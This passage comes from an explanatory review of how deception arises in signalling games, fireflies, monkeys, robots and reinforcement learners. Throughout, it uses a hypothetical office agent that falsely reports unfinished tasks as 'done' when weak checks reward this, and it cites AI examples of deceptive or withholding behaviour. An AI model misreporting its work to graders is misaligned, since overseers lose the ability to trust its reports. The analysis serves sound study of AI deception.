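They also object to Skyrms's measure of benefit, which compares the sender's payoff with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. In another of their games, a sender who misleads the receiver gets 4, and would have got 0 if he had known the truth. But an uninformative signal she also uses would have earned her 12, and her signals in that state earn 4.5 on average. If senders use a signal more when it earns more than average and less when it earns less, as in the office agent's learning rule, the misleading signal will become rarer. So the benefit Skyrms measures doesn't explain why anyone would keep sending the signal.

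The comparison can also miss a real benefit to the sender. In a third game, an amphibious female would get 10 if the male knew her type, but females have only two signals so far, and neither reveals it. She gets 5 by passing for land-dwelling and 2 by sending the other signal, so females pass for land-dwelling more and more often. Skyrms's test excludes this case because the female would have done better if the male had known the truth. An office agent whose report form offers only "done" and "not done" could be in a similar position.

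Fallis and Lewis conclude that a misleading signal is deceptive only if the sender benefits in a way that makes the signal no accident, for example because the signal is part of an equilibrium or because selection is making it more common. They drop the requirement that the receiver lose anything, because a white lie may help the person who hears it and a receiver's loss doesn't explain why a sender misleads.

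This version suits trained agents because training compares an action with the others the agent has tried. If checks are weak enough for the office agent's false reports to earn reward, training reinforces them. The agent may still make false reports early on under stricter checks, which mislead the grader without being deceptive, but training removes them.

### Fireflies that expect to be fooled

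Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Most people, including Skyrms, would call this deception. Davis uses an invented version of the case to show how hard it is to say why.

A prey firefly is exploring a new area, which contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. Mates give a mating flash. At first predators don't, so a prey firefly that sees the flash can be certain of a mate. Then predators start to imitate the flash, and eventually the prey species adapts.

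| What the area contains | Before any flash | After a flash, naive prey | After a flash, adapted prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

When a predator flashes at naive prey, the probability of the true state drops from 1/6 to 0. When it flashes at adapted prey, that probability rises from 1/6 to 1/3. The adapted firefly updates in the right direction because it already accounts for the predators' imitation, but it may still fly over and be eaten. Davis compares this with a question from an executive quoted in the book *Moral Mazes*: "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?"

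The result depends on how often predators flash. Davis's predators always do. If they flashed only one time in five, a flash would lower the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/11, even for fully adapted prey. By the formula above, a flash stops lowering that probability once predators flash as often as the average area does, which here is 40% of the time. By this measure, predators that flash less often than that deceive their prey, and they would stop doing so if they imitated mates often enough.

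A grader who knows that the office agent reports "finished" for half of its unfinished tasks, and allows for this, can still be misled. The report lowers the probability that the task is unfinished from 1/2 to 1/3, which is the wrong direction if the task is unfinished. With only two states, there is no third state, such as "nothing", for the signal to rule out, so any signal that the sender uses less often in the true state than in the false one will mislead.

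Even the number of states can be a matter of choice, as a case from the comments under Davis's post shows. Suppose 49% of people are good and say so, 49% are evil and admit it, and 2% are evil but claim to be good. An evil liar tells you that he is good. If the only states are good and evil, he has misled you, because the probability that he is evil falls from 51% to about 4%. But if "evil liar" is a separate state, which describes him more exactly, the probability of that state rises from 2% to about 4%.

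### Whether the deception has stopped

In 2017, Fallis and Lewis accepted that the predator no longer deceives prey that have adapted to its flash, though it is still sneaky and withholds information from them. For these prey, the flash shows only that the area is not empty, much as the upturned cup rules out only one hiding place. Skyrms had noted that one could read the flash as "I am the kind who sends this signal", which is true of predators as well. Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds, and their *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers a new account of what signals mean, on which imitation does mislead the receiver. *Deception as mimicry* (2024) goes further and takes mimicry as the model for all varieties of deception.

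#### Meaning from shared interests

Skyrms and Barrett separate what a signal means from the information it carries. In their game, nature chooses both the state and the context, in which the sender's and receiver's interests either coincide or conflict. They take a signal's meaning only from its use in contexts of common interest, so the boy who cried wolf doesn't change what "wolf" means. The prey and its potential mate both benefit from finding each other, so the flash means "I am a receptive female of your species". It is false when a predator sends it, however common the imitation becomes and however well the prey has adapted.

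This answer works well for agents that use human language. "The task is finished" gets its meaning from many exchanges in which both people wanted the facts known, so a false report stays false even if the grader has learned to discount it. But the account doesn't cover signals with no context of common interest, as Skyrms and Barrett acknowledge. If two programs developed a private code while competing at everything, we couldn't use the account to call any of their signals false.

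Skyrms and Barrett also show how simple reward can teach a sender to exploit a signal's meaning. In their example, low-ranking capuchin monkeys sometimes give false predator alarms near food. In field experiments, these alarms made nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40% of the time, and the caller could then take their bananas.

In the model, the urn players first learn the predator code. The sender then gets two more urns, one for safe chances to steal food and one for all other occasions. Each holds balls for sending the usual signal and balls for sending the predator signal whatever the situation. If the receiver flees on a safe chance, the sender adds two balls of the kind it drew. Over a million simulated plays, senders typically learned to give false alarms on safe chances, with a success rate of about 90%, and rarely at other times.

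The sender in Skyrms and Barrett's model registers whether there is a predator and whether it has a safe chance, but no urn represents a signal as false or a receiver as believing anything. The model therefore doesn't support their statement that successful senders "knew they were lying". The sender belongs on rung (b), with the office agent that registers an unfinished task and writes "finished" because that word has been rewarded. Skyrms and Barrett built in the option of sending the predator signal whether or not there is a predator, so the model shows how a sender learns when to give false alarms, but not how it might invent them.

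#### Measuring the wrong thing

Another reader of Davis's post argues that the probability of the true state is the wrong thing to measure. In this reader's example, someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. She asks a witness who knows where it is. She knows that two thirds of witnesses want to help her and one third want to hinder her by sending her the opposite way.

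The object is in the north, and a hostile witness tells a searcher it is in the south. She knows the witness may be hostile, so her probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Her probability for south rises more, from 1/4 to 2/3, so she walks directly away from the object. The witness has plainly deceived her, even though she now gives the truth a higher probability than before.

Fallis and Lewis offer a partial answer by judging the probabilities as a whole. One measure they mention, the Brier rule, adds up the squared errors for all the states, so a perfect score is 0. By that rule, the seeker's error grows from 0.75 to 0.89. But the adapted firefly's error shrinks from about 1.06 to 0.89, so the predator's flash is not misleading even by this measure.

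The same commenter proposes looking at what the receiver expects to gain. Suppose, in an invented example, that finding a mate is worth 10 to the prey, meeting a predator is worth −15, and an empty area is worth nothing. Before the flash, approaching is worth about 0.8 on average. After it, approaching seems worth about 1.7, but its real value is −15. The prey approaches because the flash has moved its estimate the wrong way. This measure also has a drawback, because an honest signal that only ruled out an empty area would change the estimate in the same way.

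*Altruistic deception* also defines deception by the response a signal produces. A signal deceives when it prompts behaviour that is beneficial in a different type of situation, and the receiver behaves that way only because the signal has made that situation more probable. Approaching a flash is beneficial when there is a mate, and the flash raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, so adapted prey can still be deceived.

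The definition doesn't require the receiver to be harmed. Adult pied babblers, a species of bird, give a purring call that fledglings have learned to associate with food. After an alarm, adults use the call with no food present to lead the fledglings away from predators.

#### Deception that is fair to both sides

Manolo Martínez thinks functional definitions of deception are too broad. In *Deception as Cooperation*, he treats the sender and receiver as jointly building a channel that turns states into acts, and asks how well the whole channel serves each of them. In Skyrms's mating game, the arrangement best for females gives them an average payoff of 10 and males about 8.7. The arrangement best for males gives them 10 and females about 4.7. Halfway between, females average 7.3 and males 9.3.

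One way to reach the halfway point uses a signal that sends the male to the beach. Land-dwelling females give it 70% of the time and amphibious females 30%, and otherwise they direct the male to the place he would prefer. When an amphibious female gives the beach signal, the probability of her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.30. She gets 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10, so the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's test. Martínez calculates that it also makes the male's probabilities less accurate on three standard measures, so it is misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test. He finds it awkward to call an arrangement manipulation when it is designed to be as fair as possible. Martínez points out that the male also has power over the females, because he can refuse to go to the beach.

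But an arrangement can be fair overall and still contain deceptive signals, just as a fair game of poker contains bluffs. This arrangement is also not an equilibrium, because an amphibious female would always gain by giving the beach signal more often. In *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, Davis grants that senders and receivers have different interests in what they communicate, but still distinguishes signals shaped to reflect the world from signals shaped to control what others do. The office agent's "done" is a controlling signal when training has shaped it only through the grader's response.

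### Intention defined by behaviour

Francis Ward and his co-authors started from a functional definition and later added intention. Their 2022 definition of an incentive to deceive includes deception that arises as a side effect. In one example, an AI predicts whether a diamond is in a vault. It earns its reward by giving coordinates too precise for the human operator to understand, so the operator learns nothing about the diamond. The AI gains nothing from the operator's ignorance, but it meets the definition. In another example, an AI whose goal is to avoid a launch works in a nuclear command system. It withholds an intelligence report it has not read, because the human won't launch without the report.

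Ward and colleagues suggested separating intended deception from side effects, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out definitions that do so. All of them refer only to behaviour:

- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false.
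- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason for choosing its policy. Roughly, if the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the agent would be willing to choose a different policy.
- A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the proposition, and the sender does not believe it.

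They apply these definitions to a war game. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak sender. The sender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 point for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The opponent attacks only after a retreat, so even a weak sender does better by defending (2 points) than by retreating (1 point).

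When a weak sender defends, the opponent holds back, as it would if it had observed that the sender was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed that the sender was weak. By the behavioural definition, the opponent therefore falsely believes that the sender is strong. The sender intends to prevent the attack, because a weak sender would retreat and collect 3 points if the opponent could not attack. The sender does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it observed. The sender therefore deceives the opponent.

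For the same reason, the sender does not believe that it is weak. It observes its weakness, but the observation never affects what it does and so does not count as a belief. The definition of deception requires the sender not to believe the proposition, but does not require it to believe that the proposition is false. By these definitions, a sender can intentionally deceive someone without having any belief about the matter.

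These definitions apply only to agents that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. A single firefly probably would not change its flashing, but a population of fireflies would over many generations. A trained agent with a fixed policy might keep saying "done" after doing so stopped earning reward, although more training would change that. Whether such an agent intends to deceive depends on whether the training counts as part of the agent.

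*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention more closely to the agent's own causal model of the world. An agent intends the outcomes that, according to this model, are means to the result it wants, but not the side effects. A planner that predicts how receivers will respond has such a model, but an agent with only learned habits may not. Without one, an agent can deceive only in the functional sense.

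### Deceiving and lying without the concept

All the functional definitions allow an agent without the concept of lying to deceive, but their requirements differ. An agent on rung (a), with no record of whether its task is finished, sends "done" equally often in both states. By the formula for signals, its report doesn't change a well-informed grader's probabilities. On Fallis and Lewis's 2017 account, it can deceive only a grader who has not yet learned its habits. To mislead a grader who has learned them, the agent must say "done" less often when the task is unfinished than when it is finished, so its policy must respond to the state. That requires rung (b), which the urn sender reaches with a few balls.

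Lying requires a signal that can be false, and changing probabilities is not enough to make a signal capable of being false. Skyrms and Barrett's account allows for false signals. Sobel defines a message as a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the actual state, so under the two accounts together, even an agent on rung (a) can lie. But the functional accounts don't attribute to the agent a belief that its statement is false, so meeting their conditions doesn't make it a liar in the full sense.

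Ward's behavioural definitions come closer to counting the two-box agent as a liar. When the coin is on the left, the agent says "right", and it would have said "left" if it had seen the coin on the right. By the behavioural definition, it believes the coin is on the left, so it disbelieves its own statement. If we count its training as part of the agent, it also intends the receiver to open the wrong box. But a liar in the full sense intends the receiver to believe something, and the two-box agent intends only that the receiver do something. Someone who thinks a belief is just a pattern of behaviour may see little difference between these intentions. On any other view of belief, the agent deceives but does not lie.

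## When false signals last and when honesty pays

The office agent benefits from false reports because the grader keeps accepting them. A grader who compares past reports with what later proved true can learn to discount the agent's reports, so false ones benefit the agent less. Whether false signals last once the receiver can learn depends largely on how much the sender's and receiver's interests overlap.

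In the two-box game, the agent's and the receiver's interests don't overlap at all. The receiver tries to find the coin, and the agent earns its point only if the receiver misses it. If the agent keeps naming the empty box, a receiver that learns from results will soon start opening the other one. The agent then earns more by naming the box with the coin, until the receiver learns to open the named box again and the agent goes back to naming the empty one.

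In equilibrium the messages are useless. If the coin is equally likely to be in either box, the receiver can find it half the time by ignoring the agent and picking a box at random. The agent can hold the receiver to that rate by naming a box at random. Each side can therefore guarantee itself half the points, and since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than half.

*Communication and Common Interest* describes the same collapse in general terms. If lying is common, there is no point in listening, and once nobody listens, there is no point in talking. Lasting deception therefore needs some shared interest. The capuchins' false alarms work because other alarms are about real predators, which every monkey in the group wants to escape.

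### Liars and believers in a coin-toss game

An equilibrium is a point where adaptation could stop, but populations of senders and receivers may never reach it. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) studies how senders and receivers adapt when their interests are directly opposed. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truly or falsely, and a receiver believes or disbelieves the report. If the receiver gets the result wrong, the sender gains bₛ and the receiver loses cᵣ. If the receiver gets it right, the receiver gains bᵣ and the sender loses cₛ.

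The players do no reasoning. Now and then a player compares its payoff with that of another player in the same role, and may copy that player's strategy if it earned more. Let x be the share of senders who report falsely and y the share of receivers who believe. In very large populations, these shares change at rates proportional to

dx/dt ∝ (bₛ + cₛ) x(1 − x)(2y − 1)
dy/dt ∝ −(bᵣ + cᵣ) y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

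False reporting spreads while more than half of the receivers believe, and belief declines while more than half of the senders report falsely. The shares of false reporters and believers both cycle around one half forever.

In finite populations the circling ends because chance eventually wipes out one strategy in each role, leaving no other strategy to copy. Vieira and Fontanari simulated this 100,000 times for each setting and found that the role with more at stake, meaning the larger value of b + c, usually loses, and almost always does in very large populations. Players with more at stake copy success faster, so their population tends to settle on one strategy first. The slower population then adopts whatever beats that strategy.

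Vieira and Fontanari infer that subtle, low-risk manipulation may outlast high-stakes deception. Two features of the model weaken that inference. First, senders can win without false reports. When the game starts with even shares, half of the senders' wins end with truthful senders facing receivers who disbelieve them. Second, false reporters facing believers last only because nobody tries disbelieving. A single disbeliever would earn more than the believers, and others would start to copy it. Learning agents that keep exploring would sooner or later try disbelieving.

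### Cheap talk

Most senders and receivers share some interests. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a sender can communicate when interests overlap only partly. Theirs is the standard model of cheap talk, which means messages that affect payoffs only through what the receiver does.

Suppose the office agent has completed a fraction x of a task, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. It sends a message, and the grader awards an amount of credit y. Their payoffs are

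grader: −(y − x)²
agent: −(y − x − b)².

The grader wants the credit to match the work, while the agent wants it to be higher by b, the bias. With b = 0.1, an agent that has done 40% of the task wants credit for 50%. It doesn't want credit for 90%, so its interests partly overlap with the grader's.

Exact reports cannot last. If the grader believed every figure, the agent would add 0.1. If the grader learned to subtract 0.1, the agent would gain by adding another 0.1, and so on. A vaguer language can be stable. Suppose the agent says "low" when x is below some cut a, and "high" when it is above. The grader's best response is to award the midpoint of each range, a/2 or (1 + a)/2. At the cut itself the agent must be indifferent between the two messages, so the credit it wants there, a + b, has to lie halfway between the two awards:

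a + b = ½[a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cut is at 0.3, and the grader awards 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An agent that has done exactly 30% wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both awards.

In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, Dean (2017) derives the boundaries for any number of messages and shows that neighbouring ranges must differ in length by four times the bias, b. When b is 0.1, three messages are too many, because their ranges would have lengths w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. A third message is possible only when b is below 1/12, or about 0.083. Once b reaches 0.25, the cut between "low" and "high" falls to zero, and no message carries any information.

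Even the two-message language helps both sides. The grader's average squared error falls from about 0.083 with no information to about 0.031, and the agent's average loss falls by the same amount. Crawford and Sobel showed that if the players play the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better the more similar the two sides' preferences are.

In this equilibrium, the conflict of interest makes the language vaguer but not false. "High" comes to mean "more than 30% done", and the agent sends it only when that is true. If the agent used "mostly finished" instead, a report sent at 35% would be false in the ordinary sense of the words, but a grader who knew the agent's habits would allow for that.

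There is also always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them, even if both want exactly the same thing. Economists call this babbling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes its counterpart in reinforcement learning as a channel that the agents ignore.

### Learning to exaggerate

Simple learners can find the informative equilibria without analysing the game. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two programs play a version with six states. Each program recorded how much each option had earned and increasingly chose the one that had earned the most. In 1,000 runs at each of 101 levels of bias, most pairs settled at or very near an equilibrium, and less information passed as the bias grew. With biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the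 next most informative. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this coarser version of the game.

In one variant, however, low states were more likely than high ones, and the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good responses. The result still suggests that a learning sender can exploit a learning receiver where the theory rules it out.

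In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a sender that learns from reward in much the same way, but faces a receiver that always knows the sender's current habits and responds perfectly to them. They proved that unless the bias is very small, the sender's policy never settles at an equilibrium.

In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used one message for all the highest states, or divided them into a few groups with one message each. In lower states it kept inflating, learning to send the message that belonged to a higher state, until the message once used for the lowest state was almost unused. The sender then sent that message only in occasional random trials, so the receiver treated it as uninformative and chose a middling action. That made the message attractive in the middle states, so the sender began using it there, and the inflation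 continued.

The sender therefore never stops exaggerating, yet both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium of the original game. The receiver keeps up with each shift in the language, so the messages still carry a good deal of information. Calvano and colleagues expect a receiver that adapts more slowly than the sender to learn less. That receiver's situation is probably closer to that of a human grader facing a model in training.

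### Signal costs and the Sir Philip Sidney game

Speaking takes almost no effort, but many animal signals burden the sender. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that this burden keeps signals honest, an idea known as the handicap principle. On this view, a peacock's train is good evidence of the bird's quality because only a high-quality male can bear it. Biologists call a signal honest if it matches the sender's condition, whatever the sender believes, so their "honesty" is closer to what Evans and colleagues call truthfulness.

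John Maynard Smith devised the Sir Philip Sidney game to illustrate the idea. He named it after a fatally wounded soldier who is said to have given his water to another man because that man needed it more. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* presents it as a game between a parent with food and a child that is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. The child can beg, which lowers its own chance of survival, or stay silent, and the parent then decides whether to feed it.

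Each player's payoff is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness. In an invented example, r is 0.5. Food makes the child certain to survive, but giving it away lowers the parent's chance from 1 to 0.8. Without food a needy child dies, while a healthy one survives with probability 0.7. Begging costs the child 30% of its chance of survival. If the parent feeds only children that beg, the child's payoffs are:

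| Child | Begs and gets food | Stays silent and gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Needy | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Healthy | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The needy child begs and the healthy one stays silent. Begging lowers both children's payoffs by the same amount, but only the needy child gains enough from the food to make up for it. If begging didn't lower the payoff, a healthy child would get 1.4 by begging, and the parent could no longer tell from begging which child is needy. The parent also does best by feeding a child that begs and refusing one that stays silent. Feeding a begging child gives the parent 1.15, against 1 for refusing, and refusing a silent child gives it 1.35, against 1.3 for feeding.

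Kinship can also keep begging honest, even when begging does the child no harm. Suppose a healthy child would survive without food with probability 0.95 instead of 0.7. Food would then raise its own chance by only 0.05, while the parent's loss of 0.2 counts as 0.1 to the child, so the healthy child stays silent. An unrelated child would not have this reason to stay silent.

This free but honest signal contradicts the stronger versions of the handicap principle. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes the biologist Alan Grafen as writing that any trait which signals quality "must be a handicap". Penn and Számadó (2019) review the idea's history in *The Handicap Principle* and call it erroneous. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* argues that honest signals at equilibrium can be free or even benefit the sender. On this view,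 a signal stays honest when a false one would lose the sender more than it gained. The office agent is in this position when checks are frequent, because a false "done" risks a penalty and admitting unfinished work brings none.

#### When most signals are false

Communication can continue even when begging does too little harm to keep every child honest. Suppose begging reduces the child's chance of survival by only 10%, one child in ten is needy, and the other numbers stay the same. There is then an equilibrium in which every needy child begs, about 43% of healthy children beg too, and the parent feeds about 41% of those that beg. Healthy children do equally well by begging or staying silent, and the parent does equally well by feeding a beggar or refusing.

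Roughly four in five of these begging calls are false. The false calls continue because a child that begs is still about twice as likely to be needy as the average child, so the parent has reason to respond some of the time. Each false call misleads even a receiver that knows the sender's habits, as the office agent's false reports do.

#### The game with reinforcement learners

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had two reinforcement learners play the Sidney game. The beneficiary could send no signal, a weak one at a cost of 0.25 or a strong one at a cost of 0.75, and the donor could give or keep the resource. Each pair played 500 rounds, acting at random for the first 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. Each player's reward was its own survival plus r times the other's. In the table, U is the donor's chance of survival after giving, and V is a healthy beneficiary's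 chance without the resource.

| Setting | Beneficiary never signals | Donor's most common strategy |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5, V = 0.2, U = 0.2 | 83.3% of runs | Always keep (97.1%) |
| r = 0.8, V = 0.1, U = 0.9 | 46.1% | Always give (94.6%) |
| r = 0.9, V = 0.75, U = 0.95 | 82.4% | Always give (48.2%) |

The beneficiary's most common strategy in every setting was never to signal, though in the second setting it did so in fewer than half of the runs. In that setting's other runs, the beneficiary still sent costly signals at least some of the time, even though the donor nearly always gave anyway. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game gives no incentive for honest signalling, and that the best outcome is usually for the donor to give without a signal.

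The design cannot support the first of those conclusions. Within each run the beneficiary was either always needy or never needy, so it had no changes in need to report. The donor would also have had no use for a report, because whether or not the beneficiary is needy, the donor's best choice is to keep the resource in the first setting and to give it in the other two. The experiment shows that learners often drop a signal that lowers their payoff and carries no useful information.

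Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also argue that the beneficiary never gains by signalling, but they compare its payoffs while holding the donor's action fixed. A begging child gains because begging changes what the parent does. In the invented example, a needy child gets 1.1 by begging and 0.5 by staying silent.

Their second conclusion is more secure. If half of the children in that example are needy, the parent does better by feeding every silent child than by feeding none. Parent and child then both do better on average than they do with honest begging, because no child spends resources on signalling. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann had raised the same objection to the handicap principle in the 1990s, arguing that even where costly honesty is stable, both sides may be better off with no signals at all.

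### Punishment and repeated dealing

Receivers can also discourage false signals by punishing them. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) simulates 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength. The model was inspired by paper wasps, whose facial markings show how aggressive they are. Each agent signals a caste, which may not be its own. A weak agent can bluff by signalling strength, and a strong one can lure opponents by signalling weakness. At the start, 85% of the agents signal falsely.

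In each encounter, an agent sees its opponent's signal and fights or flees. The stronger caste wins and takes 25%, 50% or 75% of the loser's resources, depending on the winner's caste, plus another 25 percentage points if the loser signalled falsely. The extra share makes punishing false signals profitable. When an agent runs out of resources, a new one replaces it and copies the signalling strategy of the richer of two agents from its caste. The agents don't remember past behaviour and are indifferent to whether their own signals are true.

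After two million steps at full strength, false signalling had almost disappeared. With the settings halved, it died out in the middle caste, but about a third of the top caste still signalled falsely. The top caste beats both others, so its members can lose a fight only to each other, and there are few chances to punish them. Clark and Kimbrough think the results suggest a mixed equilibrium, in which false signals survive as long as they are not too common.

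The evidence for a stable mixture is weaker than that. False signalling in the top caste was still declining when the runs ended, so more time might have eliminated it. False signallers in that caste were three to four times as rich as honest ones, which could mean that false signals were still beneficial, or only that the survivors had won most of their fights. Clark and Kimbrough also scaled the agents' resources and upkeep together with the punishment. In the lightest setting, the top caste averaged one death per run, so there was almost no selection against any strategy.

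Punishment can also take the form of lost trust. Suppose the office agent has an unfinished task every day, a false "done" earns 10 points and an honest "not done" earns 2. The grader discovers every false report the next day, too late to take back the points, and never rewards the agent again. If the probability of another day's work is always δ, honest reporting earns on average

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ),

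while a false report earns 10 and then nothing. Honest reporting pays better if δ is above 0.8, which corresponds to an expected run of more than five days. If the grader discovers only one false report in four, δ has to be above about 0.94, or 17 days. An agent that can tell when its last day has come gains by reporting falsely on that day, whatever the earlier probabilities were.

Lost trust can influence a learning agent only if the agent's training takes later rewards into account. Condorelli and Furlan's programs count only the reward from the current round, so no threat about the next round could affect them. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient receiver could teach a sender that does count future rewards, by penalising the messages the receiver wanted to discourage. But they assume that each receiver is one of many and has no reason to do this. A single user of a widely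 deployed model is in a similar position.

### Honesty without a concept of honesty

The same simple learning that produces exaggeration can also produce truthful signals. When Calvano and colleagues set the bias to zero, their sender learned to inform the receiver even if its messages initially carried no information. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in a certain state. The receiver's response to that message moves slightly towards the best action for that state. This raises the sender's payoff from using the message in that state, so it does so more often. In other states the message now brings a lower payoff, so the sender stops using it. In 1,000 simulations that began with uninformative messages, even the least successful sender got 98% of the benefit of perfect communication.

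A code that develops this way is arbitrary, but a small change to the payoffs can attach it to ordinary meanings. Calvano and colleagues also ran versions in which some receivers took messages at face value, or in which departing from the literal meaning carried a small penalty. The sender then learned to use the messages in their natural sense, even though its table holds only estimated payoffs and doesn't record whether a message is true.

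A sender of this kind tells the truth only while the payoffs favour honesty. Raising the bias from zero to 0.1 makes the same program constantly inflate its messages, and lowering the loss caused by begging from 30% to 10% gives healthy children a reason to start begging. A planner can switch at once, but an agent that acts on habit needs more training first.

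## Experiments with robots and game-playing agents

In the signalling models, researchers decide in advance what a sender can observe and which signals it can send. Robots and game-playing programs must also learn to move, find things and win, and any deception has to develop alongside those skills. The simplest robots are the easiest to inspect, because a short sum determines when they signal.

### Robots that light up away from food

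In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues placed colonies of ten simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper beneath them. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Robots could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight of the ten robots could fit around it.

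Each robot's controller has ten inputs. Two come from ground sensors, one for food and one for poison, and the other eight give the amount of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Three outputs drive the left track, the right track and the blue light. Every input connects directly to every output, which makes 30 weights, with no hidden layer in between. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the inputs and w₁ to w₁₀ are their weights for the light, the light is on when

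w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ > 0.

A single negative weight can make a robot turn its light off at food and on elsewhere. The food input jumps to 1 at the food and shrinks by 5% every 50 milliseconds after the robot leaves. Suppose, as an invented example, that this input has a weight of −0.8 and that the other inputs together always add 0.3. Away from the food, the sum is 0.3 and the light is on. The sum drops to −0.5 at the food, which turns the light off until about a second after the robot leaves.

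The robots started with random weights. After each generation, Floreano and colleagues selected the robots that would pass on their weights, with some mixing and mutation. They varied whether the ten robots in each colony were identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best 20% of individual robots or every robot in the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 colonies over 500 generations.

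In three of the combinations, colonies with working lights scored higher than colonies with disabled lights. In one of these, identical robots selected by colony evolved to light up near food in 12 runs and near poison in 8. In nearly all of these runs, the robots also evolved to approach the light when it signaled food and avoid it when it signaled poison.

Unrelated robots selected individually were the exception: in all 20 runs, they tended to light up when they were far from the food. In 17 of the runs, the other robots still approached the light, though one would expect them to learn to avoid it. These colonies scored lower than colonies without lights.

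Floreano and colleagues suggest that the light began as an accidental cue. Early robots switched it on at random. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, most of the blue light came from that area. Robots that drove towards blue light found food sooner, and selection spread that habit. From then on, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food. In a separate experiment, the researchers forced the robots to light up at random, and the robots did evolve an attraction to blue light.

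These robots are on rung (b) of the ladder. The food sensor gives them a record of whether they are at the food, but a single weighted sum cannot represent a light as false or another robot as believing anything. Anyone can confirm this by reading the 30 weights, which are better evidence than researchers have for any animal.

The light is a misleading signal and, on Fallis and Lewis's 2017 account, a deceptive one, because selection made it more common. The light is harder to call a false statement, because on Skyrms and Barrett's account signals get their meaning from contexts of common interest, and these robots were competitors throughout. The deception may also have been temporary. The robots' attraction to blue light fell significantly over the last 200 generations, so the receivers were still adapting when the experiment ended.

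### Learning to hide food

In a follow-up with very similar robots, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, measured how well blue light predicted the direction of the food in each generation. They ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from brightest to darkest and recorded the share of time, p₁ to p₄, that the food lay in each. Their index of information is

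I = 1 + (p₁ log p₁ + … + p₄ log p₄)/log 4,

which is 0 if brightness says nothing about the food and 1 if it always gives the direction away.

Among unrelated robots selected individually, the index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. It would have the same value if the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance, and equally often in each of the other three. By then the light was attracting crowds, so robots that turned off their lights at the food ate more. The index fell steeply until about generation 46. In the last ten generations, robots at the food had their lights on only about 12% of the time.

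Yet the light never became useless. Suppose eight of ten robots are at the food and have their lights on 12% of the time, while the other two are elsewhere and have theirs on half the time. On average, about one light is on in each place. Approaching blue light is still worthwhile because half of it comes from the food area, which covers only about 2% of the arena.

This casts some doubt on the word "deceptive" in the earlier paper. The change Mitri and colleagues tracked most closely was robots turning off their lights at the food, which is withholding, and they call it information suppression. A light far from the food does, however, mislead a robot that follows it. These robots, with 11 inputs and 33 weights, are also on rung (b).

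Mitri and colleagues explain that the robots never stopped signalling altogether because selection against signalling weakened as the light became less informative. Robots responded to the light less, so a robot that lit up at the food lost less by doing so. Eventually selection was only strong enough to balance new mutations, which left a very mixed population. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up at the food, while 11.2% lit up for more than half the time they were there.

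### False messages in a team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) began with a communication channel that already worked, unlike the robots' light, which had no meaning at the start. They trained a cooperative team of agents to move around a grid and send each other messages, which were lists of numbers computed from what each agent observed. They then replaced one member with an agent trained to maximize only its own reward, without changing the other agents.

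In two of the tasks, six agents earned points for being the first to enter a cell, either anywhere on the map or only in its right half. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking one another. The table gives the selfish agent's average score.

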